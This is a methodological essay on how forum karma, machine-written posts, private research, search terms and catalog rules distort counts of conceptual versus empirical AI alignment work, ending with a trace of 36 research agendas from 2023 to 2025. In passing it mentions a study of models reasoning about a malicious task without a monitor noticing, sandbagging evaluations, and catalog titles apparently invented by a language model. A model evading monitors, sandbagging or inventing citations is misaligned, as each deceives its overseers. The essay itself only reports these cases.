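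This probably inflates conceptual topics more than empirical ones. A model can produce a new framework for alignment without running anything, whereas a believable experiment usually needs code and data. The division isn't clean, though, since one of the one-point posts is titled *Empirical Proof of Systemic Incoherence in Large Language Models*.

The list doesn't show how each post was written, and some of the low-scoring posts must have been written entirely by people. A minimum score would not remove all the machine-written posts, since some obvious examples have reached about 20 points. The one-point posts are therefore not a count of machine-written posts, but they are a reason to report the series both with and without low-scoring posts.

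LessWrong also changed its rules in early 2026, when it began to require authors to put text that a model had written or substantially revised into labelled blocks. Its software was to reject posts that scored too high on an AI-text detector, even those from established users, and the team planned to lower the threshold. The team admitted that it had enforced the earlier rule "very inconsistently" for existing users. Of the 45 one-point posts from 2026, 41 are from January to June and four are from July onwards. Stricter filtering might explain the drop, but the rules changed some months earlier.

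A detector would not settle how much of the forum is machine-written. Neel Nanda commented that he had dictated several of his popular interpretability posts, had a model write them up, and then edited the results. The detector gave all four of the posts he linked a score of zero. The moderators were content with them because Nanda vouched for the text. An analyst who wanted to exclude machine-written work would have to decide whether to drop these posts, which describe real research by a leading figure.

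### What karma can add

Karma reflects the approval of people who saw a post and voted on it. Scores tend to rise as a site grows, because more people can vote on each post. They can also rise without any new readers, because a regular user's strong vote can grow from 6 points to 16 as they earn karma. A post with 100 points in 2018 may therefore have impressed a larger share of readers than one with 100 points in 2026.

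People keep voting on old posts, so a post's karma can change years after it was published. *Embedded Agency*, from 2018, had 220 points in an early 2026 copy of LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page and 241 in September.

Scores in the agent foundations list fall over time despite these pressures. The median is 45 points for posts from 2023 and 10 for posts from 2026. Most of the fall comes from the one-point posts. Without them, the 2026 median would be about 30. The newest posts have also had less time to collect votes.

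Karma also depends on which posts readers see. After the surge in AI posts, the LessWrong team changed the default front page in January 2023 to favour posts on rationality and world modeling. Readers can also raise, lower or hide any tag. One commenter on *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* had hidden AI posts because they caused severe anxiety, while another visited almost entirely to read them. Votes on AI posts come disproportionately from readers who visit the site for those posts.

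Comments are another measure of interest, and they don't always rise and fall with the number of posts. In the discussion of *History of LessWrong*, an older set of charts about the site, one reader thought that posts per day had stayed stable while comments per post slowly declined. There was also surprise at how few comments alignment posts received compared with the decision theory posts of earlier years.

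Ranking posts by karma within each year avoids most of the inflation. An analyst could take the top tenth of AI posts in each year and compare their conceptual share with the share among all AI posts. Suppose a year has 2,000 AI posts, of which 100 (5%) are conceptual, and the top 200 include 20 conceptual ones (10%). Some years later there are 4,000 AI posts, of which 120 (3%) are conceptual, and the top 400 include 36 conceptual ones (9%). The conceptual share has fallen by two-fifths overall but only by a tenth among the top posts. Most of the change would have come from growth in other posts that readers did not rate highly.

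The number of agent foundations posts more than doubled from 2023 to 2025, while the number with at least 100 points fell from six to four. Someone who read only the most popular posts would therefore have missed the topic's growth. These figures hint at a difference between the top posts and the rest, but they rely on a fixed cut-off rather than a proper ranking.

Popular posts often contain less research than posts with lower scores. The highest-scoring agent foundations post of 2024, with 266 points, is *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a two-minute announcement. *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, which links to a full theory paper from the same year, has 40. Among interpretability posts, Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* has 345 points and *Towards Monosemanticity* has 289. An analyst who used karma totals by tag to measure enthusiasm for experiments would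 wrongly include the votes for Nanda's essay.

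## Whose work is missing from the forums and the catalogs?

Posts, tags and votes cover only the research that somebody put on the forums. Catalogs cover more, but they miss research unless its authors make it public, put it where compilers look and describe it in words that compilers search for. The compilers then have to recognise it as part of an agenda.

Gaps alone don't distort the methodological mix. A record that caught only a tenth of all research would still give the right shares if it caught a tenth of each kind. Suppose the field produces *C* conceptual and *E* empirical pieces of work, and a record catches the fractions *p<sub>C</sub>* and *p<sub>E</sub>* of them. Then

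$$\frac{\text{conceptual work in the record}}{\text{empirical work in the record}}=\frac{C}{E}\times\frac{p_C}{p_E}$$

If the field is evenly divided and the record includes twice as large a fraction of conceptual work as of empirical work, conceptual work will make up 67% of the record instead of 50%. If the ratio of these fractions, *p<sub>C</sub>*/*p<sub>E</sub>*, changes between two dates, the record will show a false trend. Nobody has measured the fractions, but there is some evidence about which kind of work each filter removes.

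### Research that stays private

The Shallow Reviews of 2024 and 2025 use only public information, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety acknowledges that this throws its results off by "some additional unknown factor". It also leaves out most of what circulates in private Google documents and on Discord, a chat service. Kirchner and colleagues list semi-public manuscripts, informal talks and instant messages among the ways alignment researchers exchange ideas. Leaving out these private exchanges probably excludes more conceptual than empirical work, because an argument can circulate as a draft for years, while a team that has paid for a large experiment usually wants a paper from it.

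AI companies have other reasons to keep research private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, states with confidence, based on several accounts, that the leading companies hold back some safety research, but gives the reasons with much less certainty. Writing up results takes time. Some methods could also help others build more capable or dangerous systems, and published test material can end up in the training data of later models. The post also considers a less innocent explanation, "safety hoarding", in which a company keeps a useful safety technique from its competitors. The evidence for hoarding is thin, and includes a 2025 study from another industry, which found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data.

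A commenter on the post noted that scalable oversight seems to be a large part of the companies' safety research and also helps make models more capable, so companies probably don't want to publish it by default. Most of this work would be experiments on the companies' own models.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) analyses 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six universities produced. It describes companies as increasingly keeping findings internal. Because the collection contains no unpublished studies, it can't show how much research companies are withholding.

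An index of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) gives a better idea of what is missing. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no data from outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run no tests, and many product tests would not count as alignment research. But any results they are holding back would be empirical, because they would be measurements of trained models.

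Company secrecy therefore probably hides more empirical than conceptual work, although MIRI's earlier decision to stop publishing hid theory too. If companies have become more secretive as they have hired more safety researchers, the catalogs understate how much empirical work has grown.

A company can also start publishing work it used to keep private. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for alignment work "that otherwise wouldn't have been published", including sketches, notes and ideas its researchers are still exploring. A catalog that includes the blog would record more output from OpenAI even if its researchers were doing the same work as before.

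### Research published elsewhere

Compilers can miss public research if it is posted somewhere they don't look. In the discussion of *Announcing*, a forum post about OpenAI's blog, one reader said that OpenAI was now following Anthropic, which already had a site for informal research, while Google DeepMind's blog mostly shared finished papers. A member of DeepMind's team replied that they usually post informal work to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A small experiment at DeepMind is therefore likely to become a forum post, while one at Anthropic may appear only on the company's site.

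The work on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is largely empirical. In one project, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, using prompts that asked it to cheat. The model did not learn to cheat without being asked. Another project tested whether models could reason about a malicious task without a monitor noticing, and a third produced Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models. A count of forum posts misses such work unless someone links to it, so the forums look more conceptual than the field as a whole.

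Academics are harder to find because many have no connection to the forums. Leech and colleagues wrote in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that parts of AI safety had become mainstream, so it was "hard to find all of the people who don't post here". Their example was a paper at a language-processing conference that cited only the leading AI companies. Someone compiling a catalog by starting from forum posts and following citations could easily miss it.

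This problem predates the Shallow Reviews. When an overview of technical alignment appeared on LessWrong in 2022, David Krueger, then at Cambridge, called the lack of academic groups a glaring oversight and named several it had left out. Another commenter pointed out that the academics on Krueger's list were not obscure, since each had more than 1,000 citations and half had more than 10,000. One of the compilers then spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites. The compiler found the work fairly easy to summarise but struggled to tell what had motivated it, which the overview was also supposed to explain.

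Most academic machine learning papers report experiments, so leaving out academics usually removes more empirical than conceptual work. Exceptions include university groups that study game theory or the philosophy of rational choice.

Language is another barrier. The main search terms for the 2025 edition are English. That edition describes academic AI safety research in China as growing, but its lists of company outputs cover only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A reader of the 2024 edition pointed out that it omitted the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation.

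Two preprint servers have recently made it harder to publish in languages other than English. The journalist Toni Feder reported that arXiv would require a full English version of every paper from 11 February 2026. An English abstract had previously been enough. *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* states that SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists, stopped accepting papers in other languages on 1 December 2025, even those with English abstracts.

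The arXiv rule should make little difference to a count of alignment papers. According to a summary on Slashdot, only about 1% of arXiv's more than 20,000 monthly submissions are in a language other than English, or roughly 200 papers across all subjects. Authors may also use AI translators. The larger gap is research never submitted to an English-language server. Nobody seems to have counted alignment research in other languages, so it is unclear whether including it would raise the conceptual or the empirical share.

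Another arXiv rule does affect the mix of methods. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section now considers review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that language models had made both kinds of paper easy to produce, that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that arXiv regarded the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

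Someone who writes an essay on how advanced AI might deceive its developers may now have to wait for peer review or publish it on a forum, while experiments and theorems are not affected. This should make catalogs based on preprints look more empirical and affect forum data less. The announcement came on 31 October 2025, a month before the end of the period covered by the 2025 Shallow Review, so it can explain very little of that edition's small theory share. It could affect a 2026 catalog more.

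New authors also face stricter endorsement, the check arXiv uses to decide whether they may submit. According to its *latest news* page, arXiv stopped accepting institutional email addresses for endorsement on 21 January 2026. The change should delay some first papers from universities, whatever their method.

There is less evidence about people who stop posting. The 2024 Shallow Review listed MIRI's agent foundations team as inactive, but noted that some of its members were continuing their alignment work elsewhere. A researcher who moves to a company or a university can disappear from the forum data while still working on the same problem. Because a few authors wrote so many of the forum's theoretical posts, the conceptual count would fall more if they stopped posting than the empirical count would if a typical experimenter did.

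### Search terms and scope

The 2025 Shallow Review searched arXiv for "AI alignment" and "AI safety", and also for "steerability", because some academics use that term for similar work. It also searched for "alignment" alone and had to filter out papers on matching sequences, which come from an unrelated field.

Many relevant papers don't use these terms in their titles. Two examples from the 2024 edition are *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, which is game theory, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, an experiment on language models. A search would find such papers only if their abstracts used one of the terms. The reviewers partly solved this by also collecting all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, but that only adds work by people they already knew of. Both searches could miss a newcomer who writes about "robust preference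 learning".

Gavin Leech used a simpler selection rule for the 2023 edition, including any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He said he had not looked for the considerable amount of work by ordinary labs and academics who don't describe it as alignment. Much of that work is probably experimental, so the first edition may have understated the empirical share. If so, the broader searches of 2024 and 2025 would have corrected some of the error, and that correction would look like growth in the empirical share.

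Terms like "alignment" also change in meaning and popularity. Leech warned in 2023 that people were misusing "alignment" because the word brought money and goodwill. The 2024 edition cites two researchers who wanted to drop the word because it had come to mean at least six things, from preventing an AI takeover to making systems good at the tasks people specify. If more academics add "AI alignment" to abstracts about ordinary model training, a keyword search will find more empirical papers each year, even if nobody changes what they study.

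The 2025 edition covers technical safety and deliberately leaves out policy, strategy, AI rights, misuse and general tests of ability. The first three are mostly argument and the other two are largely empirical, so the exclusions remove both conceptual and empirical work. The edition still lists five outputs that aim to measure progress towards human-level generality, so the boundary isn't perfectly consistent.

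Excluding strategy work can greatly lower the conceptual share. Of the 30 technical entries in Larks's 2021 review, 15 were conceptual. The review also had 46 pieces on policy, strategy or forecasting, and counting all of them as conceptual would raise the conceptual share from 50% to 80% (61 of 76). That is too high, since a few of the 46 were experiments, but the share still depends heavily on whether an essay about AI strategy counts as alignment research. After MIRI turned to governance, the 2024 Shallow Review treated MIRI as out of scope, although it was still publishing arguments about the dangers of advanced AI.

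Output counts also leave out most criticism, because the Shallow Reviews list critiques in a separate field. The 2024 entry for shard theory listed three outputs and eight critiques. The 2025 reviewers said their coverage of critiques was "likely severely lacking". Counting critiques as outputs would raise the conceptual share because many of them are arguments, though some report experiments.

### Work that doesn't look like an agenda

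The 2024 edition excludes "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". The 2025 edition tried to include early and obscure work, but says it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". A researcher who has spent a year trying to find the right question may have nothing for a catalog to list.

This filter also affects some experimenters. The 2022 overview left out the Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR. One of the group's board members thought this was fair, because the group had no research agenda as such and was hard to summarise from outside. The 2024 Shallow Review calls the search for strange behaviour in language models "not an agenda, an input", but still gives it an entry, without a staff estimate.

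A tiny project can also get its own entry if it has a manifesto. The 2024 edition has a separate entry for work on formalising the boundary between an agent and its environment, with an estimated staff of half a person. A count of agendas can therefore overrepresent theorists who explain their programmes in public, even though it leaves out exploratory theory.

The 2024 edition at first left out Steven Byrnes's work on social instincts, although it had passed all four filters. Byrnes hopes that future developers could use an explanation of instincts such as compassion and spite to make AI systems care about people. In *My AGI safety research*, he divides the brain into a part that learns during a person's life and a part that supplies innate drives, much as a reward function does in AI training. The puzzle is how the innate part can react to something like a friend's compliment when the learning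 part has to build the concept of a friend from scratch.

Byrnes proposes mechanisms and checks them against everyday experience, evolution and the neuroscience literature. This involves no experiments on trained models, so it counts as conceptual work here. He published most of it on LessWrong and considered 2024 a "banner year" for the project. The 2023 edition had listed the agenda, with an estimated staff of one.

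The 2024 edition, published on 29 December, left out Byrnes's agenda. Two days later Byrnes pointed out the omission, added that the reviewers couldn't cover everything, and linked to his new summary. The reviewers restored the entry but did not say why they had left it out. They had started from the 2023 list and collected every Alignment Forum post, so neither secrecy nor an unusual venue explains the mistake. The 2025 edition lists the agenda with six outputs.

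Leaving out one agenda changes the conceptual share only slightly. By the broader count, 15 of the 56 agendas in the 2024 edition were conceptual, or 27%. Without Byrnes's agenda, it would have been 14 of 55, or 25%. Several such omissions could matter, especially when comparing years whose shares differ by only a few percentage points.

Comments can also bring in empirical work. A reader of the 2023 edition pointed out that it had missed Self-Other Overlap, a method meant to make models less deceptive, and the next edition listed it under the company AE Studio. But the people who ask for corrections mostly read the forums, so corrections improve the coverage of forum users most. Byrnes objected within two days, while an academic who has never heard of the Shallow Review can't ask to be included.

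AE Studio's entry had a different problem in 2025. A commenter who appeared to speak for the company reported that the links to its three outputs were correct, but the titles seemed to be a language model's inventions. A critique listed in the same entry did not seem to exist. Anyone classifying outputs by title would have relied on these apparently invented titles, so it is worth opening at least a sample of the links.

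### How a new source can create a shift

The table shows what happens if a field produces 100 conceptual and 100 empirical pieces of work every year. All the numbers are invented.

| Where the compiler looks | Conceptual work found | Empirical work found | Conceptual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum only | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| arXiv only | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| Both, counting duplicates once | 65 | 65 | 50% |

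If a compiler uses the forum one year and arXiv the next, the reported share of conceptual work will fall from 75% to 20%, even though the field hasn't changed. If the compiler keeps the forum and adds arXiv, the reported share will fall from 75% to 50%. The 50% figure is correct, but the trend is still false because the forum-only figure of 75% was too high.

The Shallow Reviews partly follow this pattern, because each edition searched academic papers more thoroughly than the last. But the search of forum posts widened too, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall in the theory share is real.

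A filter can also hide a real shift. Suppose empirical work doubles from 100 pieces in one year to 200 in a later year, but secrecy cuts the share compilers can find from 60% to 30%. They will find 60 pieces in both years and see no growth.

The best check is to run the 2025 search terms on work from 2023. If they turn up many experiments that the first edition didn't list, the apparent shift came partly from that edition's narrower search. This check would separate changes in how the compiler searched from changes in the field, but it would not reveal private research or correct for changes in vocabulary.

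### Does cross-posting solve the problem?

Kirchner and colleagues thought that using only the Alignment Forum and arXiv was unlikely to have caused a strong bias, because a "substantial fraction" of blog posts, reports and newsletter items also appear on the Forum or are announced there.

For blogs close to the community, this is plausible. Kirchner and colleagues collected 1,326 blog posts, and 74% came from three sites: MIRI's blog, AI Impacts (a forecasting project) and Qualia Computing (a blog about consciousness). Many readers of the first two also used the forums. However, Kirchner and colleagues don't report what fraction of the posts they found on the Forum. Their dataset is public, so someone could check by searching the Forum for each title.

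The argument is much weaker for academic papers. The first collection had 707 arXiv papers, and a classifier later found another 4,621 that looked like alignment research. If all of those were relevant, the first collection had only 13% of the relevant papers found in total. If just one in five was relevant, it had 43%.

Cross-posting can't have made up for most of the missing papers unless the classifier made a great many mistakes. The copy of the Forum had 2,138 posts. Even if every post had announced a different missing paper, 2,483 papers would still have had no post of their own. The Forum could have covered all the correctly included papers only if more than half of the papers the classifier added were errors. Most Forum posts did not announce papers, though a single newsletter could mention several.

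A post announcing a paper may also be classified differently from the paper itself, because the program that sorted the articles read only the opening of each post, which might not describe the experiment. And a paper is cross-posted only if its authors, or someone who reads their work, use the forums. According to the 2024 Shallow Review, more safety researchers now work outside the forum community, so the argument is probably weaker today than it was in 2022.

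## What happens in the record when an agenda ends, changes its name or goes quiet?

An agenda can appear in a catalog one year and be hard to find a few years later. Its researchers may have stopped, moved to another question or continued under a new name, and a reader who sees only the latest list can't tell which. Judging the past from that list introduces survivorship bias, because agendas that ended are missing from it.

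Suppose a field has 20 conceptual and 20 empirical agendas. Five years later, eight of the conceptual ones and 16 of the empirical ones are still active, and new agendas have brought the totals to 15 and 45. The conceptual share has fallen from 50% to 25%. But someone who reconstructs the earlier year from the agendas that are still active will count eight conceptual ones out of 24, or 33%. They will conclude that the share fell by only about eight percentage points, because survivorship bias has hidden two-thirds of the fall. If conceptual agendas had lasted longer than empirical ones, the same method would have exaggerated the fall.

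Gavin Leech wrote in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* that the active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since Leech entered the field, apart from very broad themes. If so, a 2023 list is almost useless for reconstructing the mix of agendas in 2018.

### How the Shallow Reviews record endings

Each Shallow Review has a list of inactive agendas called the "Graveyard". Since 2024, the reviews have also had a separate list of agendas and organisations with no public outputs that year, so an agenda can go quiet without being put in the Graveyard. For most entries on the two lists in 2025, the reviewers asked people involved whether the review had missed any work.

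The lists include these entries:

- **2023, inactive:** ambitious value learning; market-making; logical inductors; quantilizers (agents that pick at random among good options instead of taking the best one); iterated amplification; debate; HCH (an idealized person who can consult copies of themselves); impact measures; provably beneficial AI; oracle AI; tool AI; the alignment of "narrowly superhuman" models; automated interpretability; robots that communicate their objectives; early interpretability work at Redwood Research; a group of younger MIRI researchers; and EleutherAI's work on assistants for alignment researchers.
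- **2024, no public outputs:** Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight and xAI's Tensor Programs.
- **2024, inactive:** the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI's agent foundations team, "old-school OpenAI", David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, and experiments on interactions between language models by the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS).
- **2025, no public outputs:** Conjecture's cognitive software, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs.
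- **2025, inactive:** half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and the "science of evals".

Being on one of these lists doesn't always mean that the work stopped. More than half of the 2023 entries include a pointer to a successor or a remark that the idea continues in some form. Leech put debate there because people had begun to call it something else, but it had its own entry again in 2025, with six outputs. Krueger's laboratory had moved from Cambridge to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the 2024 edition lists it there as active. "Old-school OpenAI" is mostly a list of 14 people who had left the company. At least five of them appear elsewhere in the 2024 or 2025 edition, including Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Jan Leike at Anthropic.

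A quiet organisation can also have members who publish. The 2025 edition lists Coordinal Research, under Jacques Thibodeau's name, among the organisations without outputs. The same edition lists a post on automating AI safety as an output, and Thibodeau is an author of that post.

Most of the 2023 entries began as conceptual proposals. Counting them all as dead would therefore exaggerate how much theory had ended.

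### Tracing 36 agendas from 2023 to 2025

A better test is to start with agendas that were active in 2023 and look for each one in the later editions. The conceptual set below is all 18 agendas in the theory section of the 2023 edition. The empirical set is the first 18 agendas the reviewers listed in the rest of that edition, so the two sets are the same size and nobody chose which empirical agendas to include.

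An agenda counts as continued if it still has its own entry under much the same name in 2025, and as renamed if the entry has a new name. It counts as merged if a broader entry includes its people or its aim, and as quiet or ended if the reviewers or the researchers described it that way. The rest count as missing because they have no agenda entry in 2025 and no obvious successor, though some of them may be quiet or ended.

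| Conceptual agenda in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Proofs about power-seeking agents | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Natural abstractions | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ARC) | Heuristic arguments | Heuristic explanations | Renamed |
| Open Agency Architecture | Joint entry on formal guarantees | Guaranteed-safe AI | Merged |
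| Provably safe systems | Joint entry on formal guarantees | Guaranteed-safe AI | Merged |
| Hierarchical agency | Listed | Multi-agent theory | Merged |
| Preventing conflict between AIs | Listed | Multi-agent theory | Merged |
| Game theory for AI cooperation | Listed | Multi-agent theory | Merged |
| Understanding optimisation | Listed | Agent foundations | Merged |
| Causal models of agents | Listed | A team under Google DeepMind | Merged |
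| Shard theory | "Descendents of" shard theory | Several empirical agendas | Merged |
| Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | Cognitive software | No public outputs | Quiet |
| "Sharp left turn" group | No entry | No entry | Ended |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) | Listed | No entry | Missing |
| Boundaries between agents and environments | Listed | No entry | Missing |
| Formal measures of disempowerment | No entry | No entry | Missing |
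| Self-fulfilling predictions | No entry | No entry | Missing |

| Empirical agenda in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Red-teaming | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Concept-based interpretability | Listed | Listed, as two agendas | Continued |
| Causal abstractions | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Activation engineering | Listed | Listed | Continued |
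| Developmental interpretability | Listed | Listed | Continued |
| Control evaluations | Listed | Control | Continued |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Listed | Reverse engineering | Renamed |
| Model anomalies | Listed | Model psychopathology | Renamed |
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment | Iterative alignment | Renamed |
| Indirect deception monitoring | Listed | Lie and deception detectors | Renamed |
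| Externalised reasoning oversight | No public outputs | Chain of thought monitoring | Renamed |
| EleutherAI interpretability | Listed | Concept-based interpretability | Merged |
| Safety scaffolds | Control | Control | Merged |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (Redwood) | Other groups listed | Spread over other agendas | Merged |
| Editing facts in a model's weights | No separate entry | Unlearning | Merged |
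| Interactions between language models (ACS) | Inactive | No entry | Ended |
| Leap's interpretability tools | Listed | No entry | Missing |

The totals by method are:

| Result by 2025 | Conceptual | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 3 | 7 |
| Renamed | 1 | 5 |
| Merged | 8 | 4 |
| Quiet | 1 | 0 |
| Ended | 1 | 1 |
| Missing | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Six conceptual agendas and two empirical ones are quiet, ended or missing. With such small numbers, this is weak evidence that conceptual agendas end more often. If method made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Four conceptual agendas kept their own entry, compared with 12 empirical ones. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but half of it comes from agendas being merged into other entries.

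Whether an agenda disappears may depend more on its size than on its method. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* gives a staff estimate for each of the eight agendas that disappeared. Conjecture's had 11 full-time equivalents, and none of the others had more than five. Two of the missing conceptual agendas had $60,300 and $33,200 in funding from Manifund, a site for funding small projects. Agendas that depend on one or two people and a single grant are likely to disappear whatever method they use, and the theory section had more agendas of this kind.

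These 36 agendas also show survivorship bias. Half of them were conceptual in 2023, but of the 16 that still had their own entry in 2025, only a quarter were conceptual. Tracing the merged agendas and counting them too raises the conceptual share to 12 of 28, or 43%, which is much closer to the 2023 share.

Several of the classifications are debatable. For instance, safety scaffolds, which are layers of checks around an untrusted model, resemble the 2025 entries on both safeguards and control. Control is the better match because Redwood's researchers said in the comments on the 2023 edition that they considered their evaluations and techniques parts of one method.

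### Four agendas in detail

MIRI's agent foundations team is the clearest example of a group that ended while work on its subject continued. The reviewers listed the team as inactive in 2024. A year later, Arb Research listed ten outputs under agent foundations and named Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly of MIRI, among the people working on it. Demski also wrote two of the four outputs under tiling agents, the study of how a system could modify itself without losing its goals. Eisenstat's theory of concepts and a paper by Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI theorist, appear under natural abstractions.

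The 2025 edition ends with Demski describing how research partners slowly drifted apart over a decade. Then, after talking with Garrabrant and with the usual colleagues, Demski felt that they had "arrived at a shared space". A catalog of organisations would have listed the team as having ended in 2024, while a catalog of topics would have shown hardly any change. Neither could show how many of the team's members had left theory altogether.

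Shard theory's researchers, by contrast, stayed active but changed their method. The original theory was that an agent's behaviour comes from many separate influences, or "shards", which form during training. Researchers could then ask which kinds of training strengthen the shards that are friendly to people. The 2023 edition put the agenda under theory but described that year's outputs as "really solid empirical stuff". By 2024 the reviewers called it the "descendents of" shard theory, and one of its three listed outputs was gradient routing, a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Engineers can then remove an unwanted ability by deleting the part that holds it.

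The 2025 catalog has no entry for shard theory and lists gradient routing under unlearning. It lists Alex Turner, one of the theory's originators, under Google DeepMind and an agenda on training prompts. The work did shift from conceptual to empirical, but most of that shift had happened by 2023. Because the reviewers kept the agenda in the theory section until 2024, counting agendas by section dates the change about two years too late.

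ARC's theorists kept the same method but changed the question. The 2023 entry is about eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a model to report what it knows even when it has a reason to hide it. ARC had published nothing on this that year and was trying to develop formal "heuristic arguments" about how neural networks behave. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names the agenda after these arguments. By 2025 the agenda was called "heuristic explanations", and it aimed to predict a network's behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as testing it on a sample of inputs would.

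Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. With a good explanation of the network, researchers might get a usable estimate of how often the model fails this way without ever observing the failure.

The original question continues in the 2025 edition under a separate interpretability agenda called "extracting latent knowledge", which has nine outputs. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is among the people listed under it. So one conceptual agenda from 2023 became two, one conceptual and one largely empirical. A reader who searched for the old name would find only the empirical one and might think that ARC's theorists had given up or turned to experiments.

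The ARC entry also shows that a change in the catalog's rules can make an agenda look as if it has ended. The 2023 edition listed ARC's work in the main catalog although nothing was public. Under the rule adopted in 2024, the reviewers would have moved it to the list of agendas without outputs. Three other theory entries from 2023 have only a question mark for their outputs, so under the 2024 rule the reviewers might have removed them from the main catalog too.

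OpenAI's Superalignment team did mainly empirical work, and its agenda continued after the team ended. The team aimed to build and align an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, which would then help with the rest of the alignment problem. In 2023 the reviewers estimated that the team had about 30 staff and a computing budget of around $100 million.

The 2024 edition put the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" in the Graveyard but kept an entry for the research. A reader asked whether the team was gone too. The reader had seen press reports that OpenAI had dissolved it, that Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left, and that Leike had said the company was not giving the team the computing power it had promised. The reader had also seen no new work from OpenAI on building an automated alignment researcher.

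One reviewer replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing some of the work and that the agenda was alive elsewhere. The reader agreed with the second point and did not pursue the matter. In 2025 Arb Research recorded "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI. That year's edition still has an agenda on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, a method associated with Superalignment, but none of the people named under that agenda are on the edition's list for OpenAI. The catalog therefore gives some support both for subtracting 30 people from a count of empirical staff in 2024 and for subtracting none.

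### Leaving, changing method and relabelling

The conceptual share can fall because people leave, because they change their method, or because the compiler relabels their work. Suppose 20 people do conceptual work and 60 do empirical work, so the conceptual share is 25%. It falls to 20% if five of the 20 leave the field. It also falls to 20% if four of them switch to running experiments, or if the compiler moves four of them to another section, although in that case the field itself hasn't changed.

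Fourteen of the 18 conceptual agendas had lost their own entry by 2025. Seven lost it mainly because the reviewers merged or moved entries. Shard theory is the only clear case of a whole agenda changing its method. The other six are quiet, ended or missing, and for most of them the catalogs don't show what the people working on them did next.

The "sharp left turn" group studied how an AI system's abilities might suddenly outgrow its alignment. Its only listed output in 2023 was a post-mortem. By 2025 one former member, Thomas Kwa, was working on evaluations at METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete. At least one member therefore stayed in the field after the agenda ended, but changed method.

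The 2023 entry on understanding optimisation, which named Kwa, Alex Altair and Jacob Hilton, broke up in a similar way. By 2024 Altair had a separate entry, Hilton was at ARC, and the optimisation entry named three other people. The heading stayed the same for a year after the original three had moved to other entries.

Merging agendas can also hide a real loss of researchers. The three agendas that went into multi-agent theory had about 26 full-time equivalents between them in 2023. The combined entry has ten in 2025, even though it also covers people from other groups. The number of theorists may have fallen by more than half, or the reviewers may have estimated it differently. A change of topic also doesn't prove a change of method. Julian Stastny was listed under cooperation theory in 2023 and in 2025 was an author of an analysis listed under evaluations for sandbagging (deliberately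 underperforming on a test). Judging by its title, that analysis is also largely conceptual.

Separating the three causes would require following the named researchers instead of the headings, and classifying what each one published by the same rule. The editions list enough people to start, but many names disappear from one year to the next without explanation.

### What later readers can still find

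Most people who look into the field's past start with the posts that the sites feature. LessWrong runs a yearly review to choose the posts that have best stood the test of time. According to a comment on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a post from 2023 became eligible at the end of 2024, and the site features the top fifty or so posts prominently throughout the year.

The delay helps filter out posts that were only briefly exciting, but fifty posts are too few to measure the shares of conceptual and empirical work reliably. If half of them were about AI, replacing one experiment with one essay would change the conceptual share by four percentage points. Any bias could favour either kind of work. Experiments on old models may become outdated faster than general arguments, but voters may also pass over theoretical programmes that produced no useful results. Nobody seems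 to have sorted the winners by method.

A catalog can draw attention back to forgotten work. The 2023 edition linked to "Holtman's neglected result", a mathematical proposal by Koen Holtman for agents that accept being shut down. The proposal corrects the agent's reward so that its expected total is the same whenever shutdown comes, which gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay shutdown. One reader spent an hour or two on the paper and posted an explanation, concluding that the proposal was essentially an older one and that a further change gave the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Holtman disputed the second point.

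Holtman thought the paper's dense mathematics partly excused the neglect, and was more upset that people had also overlooked two easier follow-up papers. By the time the link started a new discussion of the work, Holtman was working on European AI policy and no longer had time to follow the forum's debates on agent foundations.

Links can also preserve mistakes. A reader of the 2023 edition pointed out that a comment by Nate Soares, listed as a critique of one plan for formal guarantees, was an attempt to summarise the plan. The reader had to correct this again in 2024 because the new edition repeated the error. Chris Lakin, who worked on boundaries, found that the entry on that agenda linked to a very old post, and supplied a better one. The agenda had no entry the following year, so readers who come across the agenda now depend on his correction.

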